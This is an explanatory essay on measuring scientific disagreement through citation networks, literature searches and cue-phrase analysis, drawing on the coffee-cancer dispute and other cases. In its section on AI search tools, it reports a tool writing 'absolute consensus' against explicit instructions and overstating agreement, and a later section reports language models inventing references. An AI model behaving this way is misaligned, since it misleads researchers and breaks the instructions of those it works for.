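# Measuring disagreement and controversy in the scientific literature

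## What disagreement in a scientific literature is

Researchers who disagree about a question usually do so in print, and their papers stay on record after the argument is over. Since the 1970s, sociologists of science and specialists in bibliometrics, the quantitative study of publications, have used those papers as data. They have developed ways to count how often papers dispute one another, sort papers by the answer they support, and map who cites whom. They want to estimate how divided a field is on a question, whether the division is growing, and when it ended, without relying entirely on participants' recollections.

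The dispute over whether coffee causes cancer is a convenient example because it was prominent and lasted decades, and its papers are easy to find. MacMahon, Yen and colleagues (1981), in *Coffee and Cancer of the Pancreas*, compared 369 pancreatic cancer patients with other hospital patients. People who drank three or more cups a day had 2.7 times the risk of people who drank none. Critics objected to the comparison group. In *Coffee and Pancreatic Cancer*, an interview in the epidemiologists' newsletter The Epi Monitor, MacMahon conceded that this group may have included many patients with gastrointestinal disorders. Such people may well drink less coffee than average, which would make the cancer patients look like heavy coffee drinkers. By then he had also seen three smaller datasets from other researchers, of which one supported the link and two showed none.

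Five years later, the team published new data in *Coffee and pancreatic cancer (chapter 2)* (Hsieh, MacMahon and colleagues, 1986). They found only a slight increase in risk among the heaviest drinkers and no longer supported the earlier reports. "It's very difficult to know what conclusions to draw from this," MacMahon told a newspaper reporter that August (*Doctors doubt own coffee-cancer finding*).

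Other researchers suspected that coffee caused bladder cancer. In 1991 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified coffee as "possibly carcinogenic" based on about 20 case–control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who do not. In 2016, after reviewing nearly 500 studies on more than 20 cancers, the agency changed the rating to "not classifiable". According to IARC's *Q&A on Monographs Volume 116* (2018), many of the early studies had not properly accounted for smoking, which raises the risk of bladder cancer and often goes together with drinking coffee.

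An argument like this leaves four kinds of evidence, each used by a different group of measures. The most direct is a sentence that disputes another paper, as when Hsieh and colleagues cite earlier reports to reject them. A sentence that refers to another work is a *citing sentence*, and researchers can search millions of these for wording that signals a dispute, or train software to classify them.

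A whole paper can also be for or against a claim. A reader can go through every study of coffee and pancreatic cancer, note each study's *position* on the claim (for, against, mixed or none) and count the studies in each category.

Citation links are a third trace of disagreement. While a question is open, authors in each camp may cite mostly their own side, so links concentrate within camps. A *citation network* is a set of papers joined by links from citing to cited work, and a *community* is a group of papers with more links among themselves than to the rest of the network.

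Coauthorship is the last trace, since authors may prefer to write with people who share their view. But the five people who wrote the 1981 coffee paper all signed the 1986 letter too, so a map that gave each person one fixed position would misplace them for part of the dispute.

### Disagreement, doubt and silence

In *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* (2021), Lamers, Boyack and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement and illustrate both with invented sentences about coffee. *Paper-level disagreement* occurs when what one paper reports or argues is not fully compatible with what another does. Two models that rest on incompatible assumptions count, even if they don't contradict each other outright. *Community-level disagreement* occurs when authors point to a controversy or lack of consensus in the wider literature without disputing the paper they cite, for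 example by writing that the evidence on coffee remains controversial. Lamers and colleagues count the two kinds together, which seems right for estimating how much dispute a field contains but would be a poor choice for working out who disagrees with whom.

*Uncertainty* is a lack of knowledge about the answer, and it can exist where nobody disagrees. IARC's *Drinking Coffee, Mate, and Very Hot Beverages* (2018), the full report behind the new rating, reaches no conclusion on coffee and some rare cancers, such as cancer of the small intestine, because few people have studied them.

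*Hedging* is wording that claims less than full certainty, such as "may" or "suggests". The 1981 paper hedged its own result when it said the association "should be evaluated with other data", but this disputes no other paper. Hedges about other people's work are not disputes either. Lamers and colleagues quote the bibliometrician Henry Small and his co-authors: "hedging does not assert that the paper is wrong". Hedging also varies by field and by whether a paper is mainly about methods, so counting hedges as disagreement would partly measure which kinds of papers were in the sample.

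Papers can disagree without citing each other. In *Why do we think we know what we know?*, Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016) collected 269 reports on whether cutting a whole population's salt intake reduces deaths, heart disease and stroke. They classified 54% as supporting the claim, 33% as contradicting it and 13% as inconclusive. The odds that one report cited another were 1.51 times as high when the two had reached the same conclusion, after adjusting for factors such as the type of report and the gap in years. So authors were to some extent leaving out the other side. If a paper cites no opposing studies, a search for disputing sentences would find no conflict in it, even though it disagrees with those studies.

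*Consensus* is agreement on a claim among nearly all the researchers who work on it. In *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, adams and Light (2015) treat it as a form of closure around one answer, and stress that it can change later and does not establish that the answer is correct. Their case shows why people want to measure consensus. When the US Supreme Court heard arguments about same-sex marriage in 2013, Justice Antonin Scalia said that sociologists disagreed considerably about how the children of same-sex couples fare. From the citation network, adams and Light concluded that researchers had reached a consensus of "no differences" early in the 21st century.

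*Settlement*, which sociologists call closure, is the point after which a claim is no longer seriously disputed in the literature. One could defend several dates for coffee. The original team backed away from its claim in 1986. *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (Shwed and Bearman, 2010) listed coffee's non-carcinogenicity among claims now considered facts, although the official rating remained "possibly carcinogenic" until 2016. Even the new rating, "not classifiable", means only that the data do not allow a conclusion, not that coffee is safe.

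Much of this spread comes from treating several claims as one. "Does coffee cause cancer?" has no single date of settlement because it combines separate questions about different cancers. For pancreatic cancer, IARC found no association across 20 cohort studies (which follow people over time) and 22 case–control studies. For bladder cancer, 11 cohort studies gave inconsistent results. For liver cancer, all 14 cohort studies found less cancer among coffee drinkers.

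*Polarization* is the movement of views or groups towards separate camps, which is more than variety of opinion. The salt literature looks like a case of it, because researchers took opposite positions on the same claim, tended to cite their own side, and rarely wrote with the other. The index that Trinquart and colleagues report implies that roughly five in six co-authorship links joined people with the same position. This probably overstates the divide, because an author's position came from the reports they had signed, so two people who published only together automatically had the same position. The study also pools reports from 1978 to 2014 into one network, so it is good evidence that camps existed but cannot show whether they were moving apart.

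Specialization can look like disagreement on a map of a literature. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of two decades of articles in two HIV/AIDS journals, found that research communities became more segregated between 1988 and 2008. A virologist who studies how the virus enters a cell and a sociologist who studies condom use have little reason to cite each other, even though they don't disagree about any claim. Modularity, the measure of segregation, dropped sharply in both journals after they began to put discipline-like labels on articles, but the labels are unlikely to have made opinions about HIV converge.

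Separation and lack of consensus can also occur together. Petrovich (2018), in *Accumulation of Knowledge in Para-Scientific Areas. The Case of Analytic Philosophy*, read the citations in 60 philosophy papers published between 1950 and 2009. He found that philosophers had started to build on earlier work as scientists do, but that consensus had not risen to match. He suggests that this is because the field split into sub-fields. Telling polarization from specialization therefore requires checking whether the groups are answering the same question.

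### Three ways to link papers

Citation maps use three kinds of link, all of which can be shown with four papers drawn as dots on a page. Two older papers, A and B, are at the bottom. A reports that coffee raises the risk of pancreatic cancer, and B reports that it does not. Two newer papers, C and D, are at the top, and each lists both A and B in its references. Four arrows, one from each newer paper to each older one, represent the *citations*.

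A line between A and B represents a *co-citation* link with a strength of 2, because two later papers cite them together. A line between C and D represents a *bibliographic coupling* link, also with a strength of 2, because they have two references in common. Papers can have either kind of link without citing each other.

Reference lists do not change after publication, so the coupling between C and D will always be 2. But if a fifth paper cites both A and B next year, their co-citation strength will rise to 3. Coupling is therefore useful for new papers, which nobody has had time to cite, while co-citation shows how later researchers use older ones.

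In practice, the maps also leave out many papers. *Trends and Hotspots in Nanoparticles for the Targeted Delivery of Nucleic Acids*, a fairly typical study of 1,221 papers, built its co-citation network from only the 50 most cited references of each year. This cutoff is sensible for finding a field's main topics but risky for studying a dispute, because a dissenting paper that few people cite would never appear.

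More fundamentally, none of these links records what the authors thought. If C accepts A and rejects B, while D does the reverse, the drawing stays the same. A and B appear side by side because people argue about them, and C and D appear closely related although they reached opposite conclusions.

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark raised this objection to Shwed and Bearman's use of citation networks. They argued that the method is of little value unless it separates positive citations from negative ones (those that dispute or criticize the cited work, or report a conflict with it). In *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman (2012) replied that someone would have to classify the citations, which would bring back the expert judgment they had set out to avoid. The critics are right about any single link. The reply works only if the pattern of the whole network carries information that the separate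 links lack.

### Latour's black box

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, gives the reason to expect such a pattern. In *Science in Action*, Latour (1987) borrowed the term *black box* from cybernetics, where engineers draw a box in place of machinery too complex to show and need to know only what goes in and what comes out. He applied the term to claims so well accepted that anyone using them no longer questions them. In 1951, for example, James Watson and Francis Crick could not yet tell whether DNA had two strands or three, or whether its phosphates lay on the inside or the outside. In 1985, a programmer at the Institut Pasteur in Paris wrote software that drew the double helix without needing to think about whether the shape was right. Latour calls the earlier state "science in the making" and the later one "ready made science".

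Researchers can test this idea with citations. While a question is open, authors have to choose which earlier papers to believe, and their citations should divide accordingly. Once it is settled, later authors can take the result as given and move on to new questions, so the old division should matter less to the shape of the citation network. Shwed and Bearman report that internal divisions do become less important to the network's overall structure as consensus forms.

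A claim that scientists no longer dispute may still be wrong. Watson copied the chemical forms of the DNA bases from several textbooks, which all agreed. The crystallographer Jerry Donohue told him that the textbooks were wrong, and Watson had to give up the model he had built on them. In a citation network, the organic chemistry behind those textbooks might have looked thoroughly settled.

Authors may also stop citing a claim because it is widely accepted. The sociologist Robert Merton described how a finding can become so familiar that authors use it without citing anyone, and Petrovich mentions this as one reason why citations give an incomplete picture of how knowledge accumulates. Hardly anyone who mentions the double helix now needs to cite a source for its shape. Citations are missing here because researchers agree, whereas in the salt literature they were missing at least partly because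 researchers were divided, so a missing citation alone doesn't show whether a claim is accepted.

### From reading by hand to full text

By the early 1970s, administrators and researchers were using citation counts to judge individuals, institutions and whole countries. An early study, Moravcsik and Murugesan's *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations* (1975), examined whether the counts deserved that trust. According to Petrovich, they classified the citations in 30 articles on theoretical high energy physics by whether each one concerned an idea or a tool, was needed by the citing paper or made only in passing ("perfunctory"), built on the cited work or offered an alternative ("juxtapositional"), confirmed the cited work or disputed it ("negational"), and was valuable or redundant. Disagreement falls under the juxtapositional and negational headings. They judged 41% of the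 citations perfunctory, which in their view cast "serious doubts" on citations as a sign of quality. Lamers and colleagues object that categories drawn up by hand from so small a sample are hard to validate, although Murugesan and Moravcsik's *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties* (1978) did test whether the classification was reproducible and extended it to other specialties within theoretical physics. Classifying citations in thousands of papers was held back by lack of access to their text. A citation index records that C cites A, but researchers need the citing sentence to learn whether C rejects A. A review of the field, *A Decade of In-text Citation Analysis based on Natural Language Processing* (2020), credits open access to full texts and better techniques with changing how researchers study the wording around citations. Older papers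 remain a problem. Lamers and colleagues used journals from Elsevier, the largest publisher, and had to drop everything from before 1998 because so few full-text records existed. A search of that collection therefore can't cover the main years of the coffee dispute.

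## Choosing the disputed claim and collecting the papers

A study of disagreement starts with a claim that a paper can support or contradict, such as "Adults who drink three or more cups of coffee a day have a higher risk of pancreatic cancer than adults who drink none, after adjustment for smoking." MacMahon's 1981 paper supports that claim, and a study that found no difference would count against it. The topic "coffee and cancer" contains no claim to test, and the question "Does coffee cause cancer?" covers several cancers with different answers.

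Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, define a scientific claim as an "atomic verifiable statement" that expresses a finding about one aspect of something and can be checked against a single source. They exclude opinions, such as the view that governments should make people stand six feet apart. They also split compound claims. For example, they would separate the claim that coronavirus droplets can travel six feet from the claim that they can stay in the air for three hours, because a study could confirm one and refute the other. *SciClaims* (2025), which describes software for checking biomedical claims, also excludes sentences that only report what a study investigates. It would reject "The study investigates how blue light affects melatonin" but accept "blue light before sleep lowers melatonin."

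The strictness of the claim can affect the measured level of agreement more than anything the researcher does later. For *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), by John Cook and colleagues, volunteers rated 11,944 climate abstracts. Of the abstracts that took a position, 97.1% endorsed human-caused warming. Legates and colleagues counted only abstracts stating that humans had caused more than half of recent warming, and got 0.3% from the same set. The volunteers had put 64 abstracts in that class, but Legates and colleagues rejected 23 of them as wrongly rated and divided the remaining 41 by all 11,944, including the two-thirds that took no position.

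Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014), in *24 Critical Errors in Tol (2014)*, object to both steps. They are right about the division, because an abstract that never mentions the cause of warming is not evidence of dissent. But "humans are causing warming" and "humans have caused most of the warming" are different claims, and a researcher should choose between them before counting.

Some papers discuss a claim but leave it open, so *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) adds an "uncertain" verdict to the usual "support" and "refute". However, its "refute" verdict also covers claims that only lack evidence. That suits a fact-checker deciding whether to accept a claim, but in a count of positions it would record a lack of evidence as opposition.

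### Search terms

Cook's team searched for "global climate change" or "global warming". Tol repeated the query in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014) and got 13,458 papers. When he dropped "global" from the first phrase, he got 53,359. Cook and colleagues replied that "climate change" often means regional change, and that Tol had no evidence that a wider search would alter the result. Tol could not tell the direction of the bias, and he had "no doubt" that the literature overwhelmingly supports human-caused warming.

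His better point is that some papers matched the search terms but were about something else. Using the volunteers' ratings, he calculated 99.4% agreement among papers on the impacts of warming and ways to limit it, and 92.8% among papers on methods and past climates, which are closer to the question of cause. So a broad search can lower the measured disagreement by including people who take the claim for granted. Cook and colleagues see no error in this, because researchers move on to impacts once they accept the cause. Whether to include such papers depends on whether one wants to measure agreement among everyone who relies on the claim or only among those who test it. The same-sex parenting corpus that adams and Light used also contained off-topic papers.

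Words such as "controversy" should stay out of the query because they select papers that mention a dispute. Loaded terms are harder to spot. If one camp has its own name for the phenomenon, a query that uses only that name will mostly find that camp's papers.

Medical researchers usually divide a question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome, and list synonyms for each. This division also helps software write search queries. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) tested machine-written queries on 81 published reviews. The queries found an average of 62% of the target papers, and 87% when the system first extracted the four parts of the question.

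### Databases

Web of Science is a subscription index of selected journals. OpenAlex is free and lists 271.3 million works, including preprints, books and datasets. Semantic Scholar is a free search engine from the Allen Institute for AI.

A wider database includes more work from the margins of a field. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) counted 890,981 African publications with a DOI (a permanent identifier) in OpenAlex and 277,636 in Web of Science. Tol's climate query returned 54% more papers in Scopus, Elsevier's subscription index, than in Web of Science. He suggests that young and obscure journals are more likely to publish unorthodox work, in which case Web of Science would understate dissent. This is plausible, but Cook and colleagues point out that he offers no evidence for it.

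OpenAlex has broad coverage, but many of its records are incomplete. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, found no references in 64% of its records and no abstract in 40%. They also cite a comparison of 16.8 million recent publications, for which OpenAlex held 586 million references and Web of Science held 725 million. One reason is that OpenAlex discards references to works outside its index, while Web of Science and Scopus keep them as bare entries. OpenAlex also contains duplicate records. One *Nature* article has 3,729 citations under its own record and 66,550 under a second record taken from PubMed, the medical index. On a citation map, that article would appear as two dots, and the papers citing each one might look like separate communities.

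*Analysis of the Publication and Document Types in OpenAlex, Web of Science* (2024) reports that Semantic Scholar gives a document type for only 37% of its items, which makes it hard to filter out editorials and letters. But filtering them out may be a mistake in a study of disagreement. For example, Hsieh and colleagues used a letter to back away from the coffee claim.

Missing references can even produce a false trend. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, re-examined a prominent finding that papers have become less "disruptive". The measure behind it is

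CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Holst and colleagues checked a random sample of papers with that score and no recorded references, and 93% did have references in the original document. As record-keeping improved, there were fewer false maximums, and the average fell.

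The original team replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline survives when they exclude such papers, and that the critics' data contained three times as many of them. Whoever is right about disruption, missing references could also distort a study of polarization. If early papers lack references and later ones have them, two camps may seem to converge only because the records improved.

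### Which texts and papers to keep

Abstracts are easier to get than full texts and quicker to read, but they often leave out a paper's position. Wadden and colleagues found evidence for or against a claim in 63% of the cited abstracts they checked. In the climate study, 66.4% of abstracts took no position, but when authors rated their own full papers, only 35.5% did. Among papers with a position, the rate of endorsement was nearly the same (97.1% from abstracts and 97.2% from authors' ratings), so relying on abstracts in that study raised the share of papers with no position but barely changed the measured level of agreement. Missing abstracts are also concentrated among certain publishers. Borrego and Urbano cite a finding that Elsevier, Taylor & Francis and some other large publishers supplied no abstracts in 2023 and 2024 to Crossref, OpenAlex's main source for publishers' records.

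Full-text search finds far more papers, but many of them are barely relevant. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) report that a search for "Spanish plume", a weather pattern, gave 11 results in Web of Science, which searches titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which searches full text. Of the 102 articles in their benchmark collection, 84 mention the plume only in passing.

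Preprints appear before journal articles and include work that journals reject, so a sample without them will probably date the start of a dispute too late and may miss some dissent. If preprints are included, the same study can appear as both a preprint and an article, and its position is then counted twice. The simplest remedy is to keep one record per study, with the date of its first version.

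An English-only sample will miss a camp that publishes mainly in, say, Chinese. About 75% of OpenAlex is in English, compared with 95% of Web of Science, according to earlier work summarized in *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025). But authors who write in different languages may cite each other less, so a multilingual map can show communities that reflect language rather than opinion.

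Keeping only highly cited papers can hide a disagreement, because researchers do not cite all results equally. It does make a large literature manageable, and Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, kept the top 10% of each year's superconductivity papers. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects*, a study of research on the plastics chemical bisphenol A, found that positive studies were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as negative ones. The gap was much wider in *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke*, where trials of the clot-dissolving drug tPA that showed a benefit had more than three times the citations of neutral trials and nearly ten times those of negative ones. A citation cutoff in such a field would remove most of the papers on one side, and the remaining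 papers would appear to agree.

### Estimating what the search missed

*Recall* is the share of all relevant papers that a search finds, and *precision* is the share of its results that are relevant. A reader can estimate precision by checking a random sample of the results. For *Comparing Retrieval Strategies to Capture Interdisciplinary Scientific Research* (2025), reviewers checked samples of 522 papers from four searches for work joining neuroscience and computer science, and precision ranged from 40% to 62%.

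Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the papers the search missed. Reviewers usually estimate it by checking how many papers already known to be relevant the search finds. *The use of controlled vocabularies in requirements engineering activities* (2017), a plan for a literature review, uses a set of known papers from an outside expert and requires the search to find at least 80% of them. In *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), the search found 14 of 15 known papers. A wider query found all 15 but increased the number of hits from 5,018 to 347,666, and the reviewers sensibly kept the narrower one.

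The known papers for a disputed claim should come from both sides, and the researcher should calculate recall for each side separately. Suppose a search on the coffee claim returns 1,000 papers. A reader checks 200 at random and finds 120 relevant, 80 for the claim and 40 against. Precision is 60%, give or take about 7 percentage points, so the results should contain about 600 relevant papers, 400 for and 200 against. The researcher also has 45 known papers, drawn from reviews by both sides.

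| Position | Known papers | Found by the search | Recall | Relevant papers in the results | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 25 | 20 | 80% | 400 | 500 |
| Against | 20 | 10 | 50% | 200 | 400 |
| Both | 45 | 30 | 67% | 600 | 900 |

The search missed about 300 relevant papers, about 200 of which oppose the claim. Opposing papers make up a third of the relevant papers it found but about 44% of the whole relevant literature. These estimates are rough, since finding 10 of 20 known papers is compatible with a true recall from about 30% to 70%. Still, the gap is wide enough to justify looking at the known papers the search missed and adding the terms they use.

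A second check is to sample the papers the query missed. *Evaluating approaches to identifying research supporting the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals* (2022) did this by taking journals devoted to a subject and examining about 50 publications that the query had not retrieved. If a journal has 1,000 papers and the query finds 600, all relevant, recall is 60% assuming every paper in the journal is relevant. But if only 20 of 50 sampled misses are relevant, then about 160 of the 400 missed papers are relevant, and recall is about 79% (600 out of 760).

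### Searching with AI tools

The Spanish plume study tested whether AI tools can collect the papers. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five of them to find every peer-reviewed article containing the phrase, and compared the results with the 102 articles from an earlier manual review. The best tool, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found 42. ChatGPT Deep Research found 40, Gemini Deep Research 16, Claude Code 15 and Claude's web interface 7. Together they found 57, though Gemini reported another 19 articles without naming them.

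Much of the problem was lack of access. After the researchers signed in through a university library, Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. The login also got the tools past sites that had blocked them, so the test cannot separate that effect from the effect of library access. Without the login, the five tools together found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. This is a serious bias for anyone tracing a dispute, because the early papers, written when the question was most open, are the most likely to be missing.

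The tools also had trouble once they had the articles. Given all 102, three tools recognized the 18 that discussed the plume in substance, but they also classed 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantive. When asked to write about areas of agreement, they overstated them. One wrote of "absolute consensus", although the instructions forbade calling anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. The study covers one topic and ran each tool once per task, using versions from July and August 2026. Newer versions may well read better, but they would still need access to paywalled journals.

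### References to papers that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent references, and authors copy them into their papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The team looked up each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, then searched Google Scholar for those it hadn't found. Some genuine references can't be found this way either, so the team took the failure rate from before language models became widespread as a baseline and counted only the excess.

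By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. An extrapolation can't be that exact. They consider the figure a lower bound, and it covers only these four archives.

Removing a few bad papers would not solve the problem, because in most affected papers only a small share of the references are invented. Journals catch few of these references. In the bioRxiv preprints that the team traced to publication, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

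The effect of invented references on a citation network depends on the database. OpenAlex drops references to works it does not index, so many invented ones will disappear. If a database keeps them, the network gains nodes with no text and no references of their own. Two papers that cite the same invented title also gain a bibliographic coupling link, even though they share no real source. This can already happen, since Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only as references in other papers. Loose matching software may instead attach an invented reference to a similar real paper. Invented references that name real authors tend to name prominent ones, so this error would make central authors look more central than they are.

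Rates this low are unlikely to create or dissolve a large camp. They could matter where a finding depends on a few links between two camps, or where a study compares recent years with those before the excess began in 2023. False links can also come from the database. Borrego and Urbano describe an investigation of three journals from one publisher, in which at least 9% of the references registered with Crossref did not appear in the articles.

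A researcher can run the analysis with every reference included, then again without those that match no known work. Deleting these will also remove some genuine but obscure sources, probably including many not in English. It won't catch real papers cited for claims they do not make, which Zhao and colleagues believe are more common than invented ones.

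## Finding disagreement with cue phrases

After collecting the papers, a researcher can search them for *cue phrases*, which are words or combinations of words that signal disagreement, such as "controversial" or "contrary to". Lamers and colleagues ran a very large search of this kind, covering every subject in which Elsevier publishes. Their method requires full text but no trained software, so other researchers can repeat it on a single dispute.

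### The procedure

Lamers and colleagues started with 4,776,340 English-language papers from 1998 to 2016. They kept only the 145,351,937 citing sentences, about 30 per paper.

They then chose 13 *signal terms*, some from earlier studies and others from online thesauruses: "challenge", "conflict", "contradict", "contrary", "contrast", "controversy", "debate", "differ", "disagree", "disprove", "no consensus", "questionable" and "refute". The search included variants such as "controversial". It excluded negations such as "no conflict" and common phrases that don't indicate scientific disagreement, such as "consensus sequence", a term from genetics, and "strongly disagree", which often appears in questionnaires. About 3.1% of the citing sentences contained a signal term. "Differ" appeared in two million of them and "disprove" in fewer than 3,000.

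Many of these sentences had nothing to do with disputes between researchers, so the team added four sets of *filter terms*. One set refers to studies ("study", "literature", "earlier work"), one to ideas ("theory", "hypothesis", "assumption"), one to methods ("model", "approach", "technique") and one to results ("finding", "evidence", "data"). They searched for each of the 13 signal terms alone and with each filter set, for a total of 65 queries, allowing at most four words between signal and filter.

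To test the queries, Lamers and colleagues drew 50 random sentences from each (one query had only 40). Two of the seven authors, picked at random for each query, marked every sentence as a valid or invalid case of disagreement. They saw only the sentence, not the paper's title, authors or field. A query's *validity* is the share of its sampled sentences that both coders marked valid. The team kept the queries that reached 80%, which left 23 queries and 455,625 sentences.

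The two coders gave the same answer for 85.5% of sentences. Some of that agreement is luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Coders agreed that 61.6% of the sentences were valid and disagreed about 14.5%, so the average coder marked about 69% valid. Two people who marked sentences at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time. The coders agreed on 85.5%, so kappa is (0.855 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about 0.66, which most people would call good agreement. One of the journal's reviewers objected that other coders might judge differently. Lamers and colleagues replied that they had worked out the criteria together and mixed the pairs of coders. But their agreement shows only that seven people who wrote a definition together can apply it consistently, and outsiders might well agree less.

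Fifty sentences is also a small sample. A query that is right 80% of the time could easily score from 70% to 90%, so luck probably decided which queries near the cutoff were kept. This has a limited effect on the final set, because most of its sentences come from a few queries that were safely above the cutoff. "Controversy" and "debate" on their own returned 154,608 and 150,617 sentences, up to two-thirds of the set.

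### Why "no consensus" works and "contrast" does not

The coders accepted "These observations are rather in contradiction with Smith et al.'s", which sets one group's results against another's. They also accepted a sentence in which the author acknowledges the evidence for an idea but adds, without taking a side, that "there are also recent conflicting reports".

They rejected a sentence about the "Graph Model for Conflict Resolution" because conflict is the topic being studied. They also rejected one about an extension study with "conflicting" results, since the conflict was within a single study. Another rejected sentence quotes a review's recommendation that future researchers "challenge the assumptions and analysis of the theory". The filter terms "assumptions" and "analysis" both appear near "challenge", but the citing authors are only reporting the recommendation.

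Filter terms can even cause errors. Lamers and colleagues list a sentence about a "human challenge model", which matches "challenge" plus the methods word "model". The phrase refers to a medical trial in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, not to a disagreement.

"No consensus" was valid 94.9% of the time on average across its five queries. Apart from the genetics terms, the phrase is used almost only to describe the state of opinion among researchers. "Contrast" on its own was valid only 20% of the time, because it can introduce any comparison, as in "In contrast to tea, coffee contains a lot of caffeine", or refer to the "contrast agents" that radiologists inject to make blood vessels visible. Adding an ideas word raised its validity to 80%, presumably because people who write "in contrast to this hypothesis" usually mean to dispute it. Adding a methods word left it at 20%,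 since someone who writes "in contrast to this method" may just be describing an alternative.

### Results by field

Lamers and colleagues could match 3.9 million of the papers, all from 2000 to 2015, to a subject classification. In this set, 0.31% of citing sentences matched one of the 23 queries. The table also shows the results for a lower cutoff of 70%, which added 13 queries.

| Field | Rate at 80% cutoff | Rate at 70% cutoff | Change per year, in percentage points (80% cutoff) | Rate for citations of others ÷ rate for self-citations |
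|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.61% | 0.78% | −0.0033 | 1.6 |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 0.41% | 0.50% | +0.0017 | 2.5 |
| Life and earth sciences | 0.29% | 0.36% | +0.0018 | 1.9 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.15% | 0.20% | −0.0045 | 2.2 |
| Mathematics and computer science (including AI) | 0.06% | 0.15% | −0.0019 | 2.2 |

Within these broad fields, rates tended to be high in subfields that deal with people and policy, such as health economics, marine policy and transportation research. They also tended to be high in paleontology and parts of geology, where researchers study the distant past and cannot easily run experiments.

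The overall rate hardly changed over the 15 years. The clearest trend was in the physical sciences and engineering, where the rate fell by 35%, from one sentence in 529 to one in 809. It fell by 24% in mathematics and computer science and by 5% in the social sciences and humanities. Lamers and colleagues suggest that physicists may have entered a calmer period in which they share a framework, or that larger teams settle more of their differences before they publish. They doubt that changes in wording are responsible, because no single query accounts for the trends. That rules out one word going out of fashion, but not a general move towards politer prose or a change in which subfields publish the most.

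Overall, authors dispute recent papers more often than old ones, with a small peak when the cited paper is five to nine years old. This pattern comes mainly from the social sciences and biomedicine. In the physical sciences and in mathematics and computer science, the rate of disagreement rises steadily with the cited paper's age. So if objections to a biomedical paper become rarer as it gets older, that may be normal for the field rather than a sign that the question is settled.

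The best evidence that the queries pick up real disagreement comes from *self-citations*, in which the citing and cited papers share an author. People rarely dispute their own work, so a valid measure should give a lower rate for self-citations. Citations of other people's work did match the queries 2.4 times as often as self-citations. There would be little reason to expect this gap if most of the matches were stray uses of words like "debate".

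When the team lowered the cutoff, the rate in mathematics and computer science more than doubled, while in other fields it rose by between a fifth and a third. The self-citation gap in mathematics and computer science shrank from 2.2 to 1.3, which suggests that many of the new matches were false. Part of the jump probably came from adding the query "contradict" on its own, because mathematicians write "contradiction" when they prove a statement by showing that its opposite is impossible.

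Lamers and colleagues call their results robust because the five fields stay in the same order at both cutoffs. This is true, but the gap between the top and bottom fields falls from about tenfold to about fivefold, so the size of the gap depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. (They also write that the rate for the social sciences rose by 17 percentage points. Their own table shows a rise of 0.17.)

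### How much the search misses

A rate of 0.31% does not mean that researchers disagree in only 0.31% of citing sentences. The two are related by

true rate = measured rate × precision / recall,

where precision and recall now refer to sentences instead of papers. Suppose precision is 88%. If recall is 50%, the true rate is about 0.55%, and if recall is 10%, it is about 2.7%. Lamers and colleagues never measured recall, so nobody knows which is closer.

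They deliberately favored precision, which meant missing many real disagreements. "Contrast" on its own appeared in 1,257,866 sentences. If 20% of those were valid, discarding this query lost about 250,000 real disagreements, equal to more than half the final set. The figure is rough because it depends on a sample of 50, but several other common terms also failed the test.

Other disagreements contain no signal term. A 2003 review questioned whether "lipid rafts", small patches of fat molecules in cell membranes, exist. Authors who cite it write that rafts "still remain a hypothesis" or that the evidence for them "remains elusive", and the search misses both. It also misses objections that come in the sentence after the citation. In their reply to the reviewers, Lamers and colleagues invented a passage in which one sentence says that the link between coffee and cancer has been studied intensively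 and the next says that the findings are "often contradictory and conflicting". If the reference is in the first sentence, the search does not cover the second. The team tried including neighbouring sentences, but this created technical problems and helped little.

The reviewers also pointed out that the studies filter lacks the words "research" and "investigation", and that the ideas filter lacks "concept" and "claim". They noticed that the draft called disagreement relatively rare. A method that sacrifices recall for precision can't support that conclusion, and the authors deleted it.

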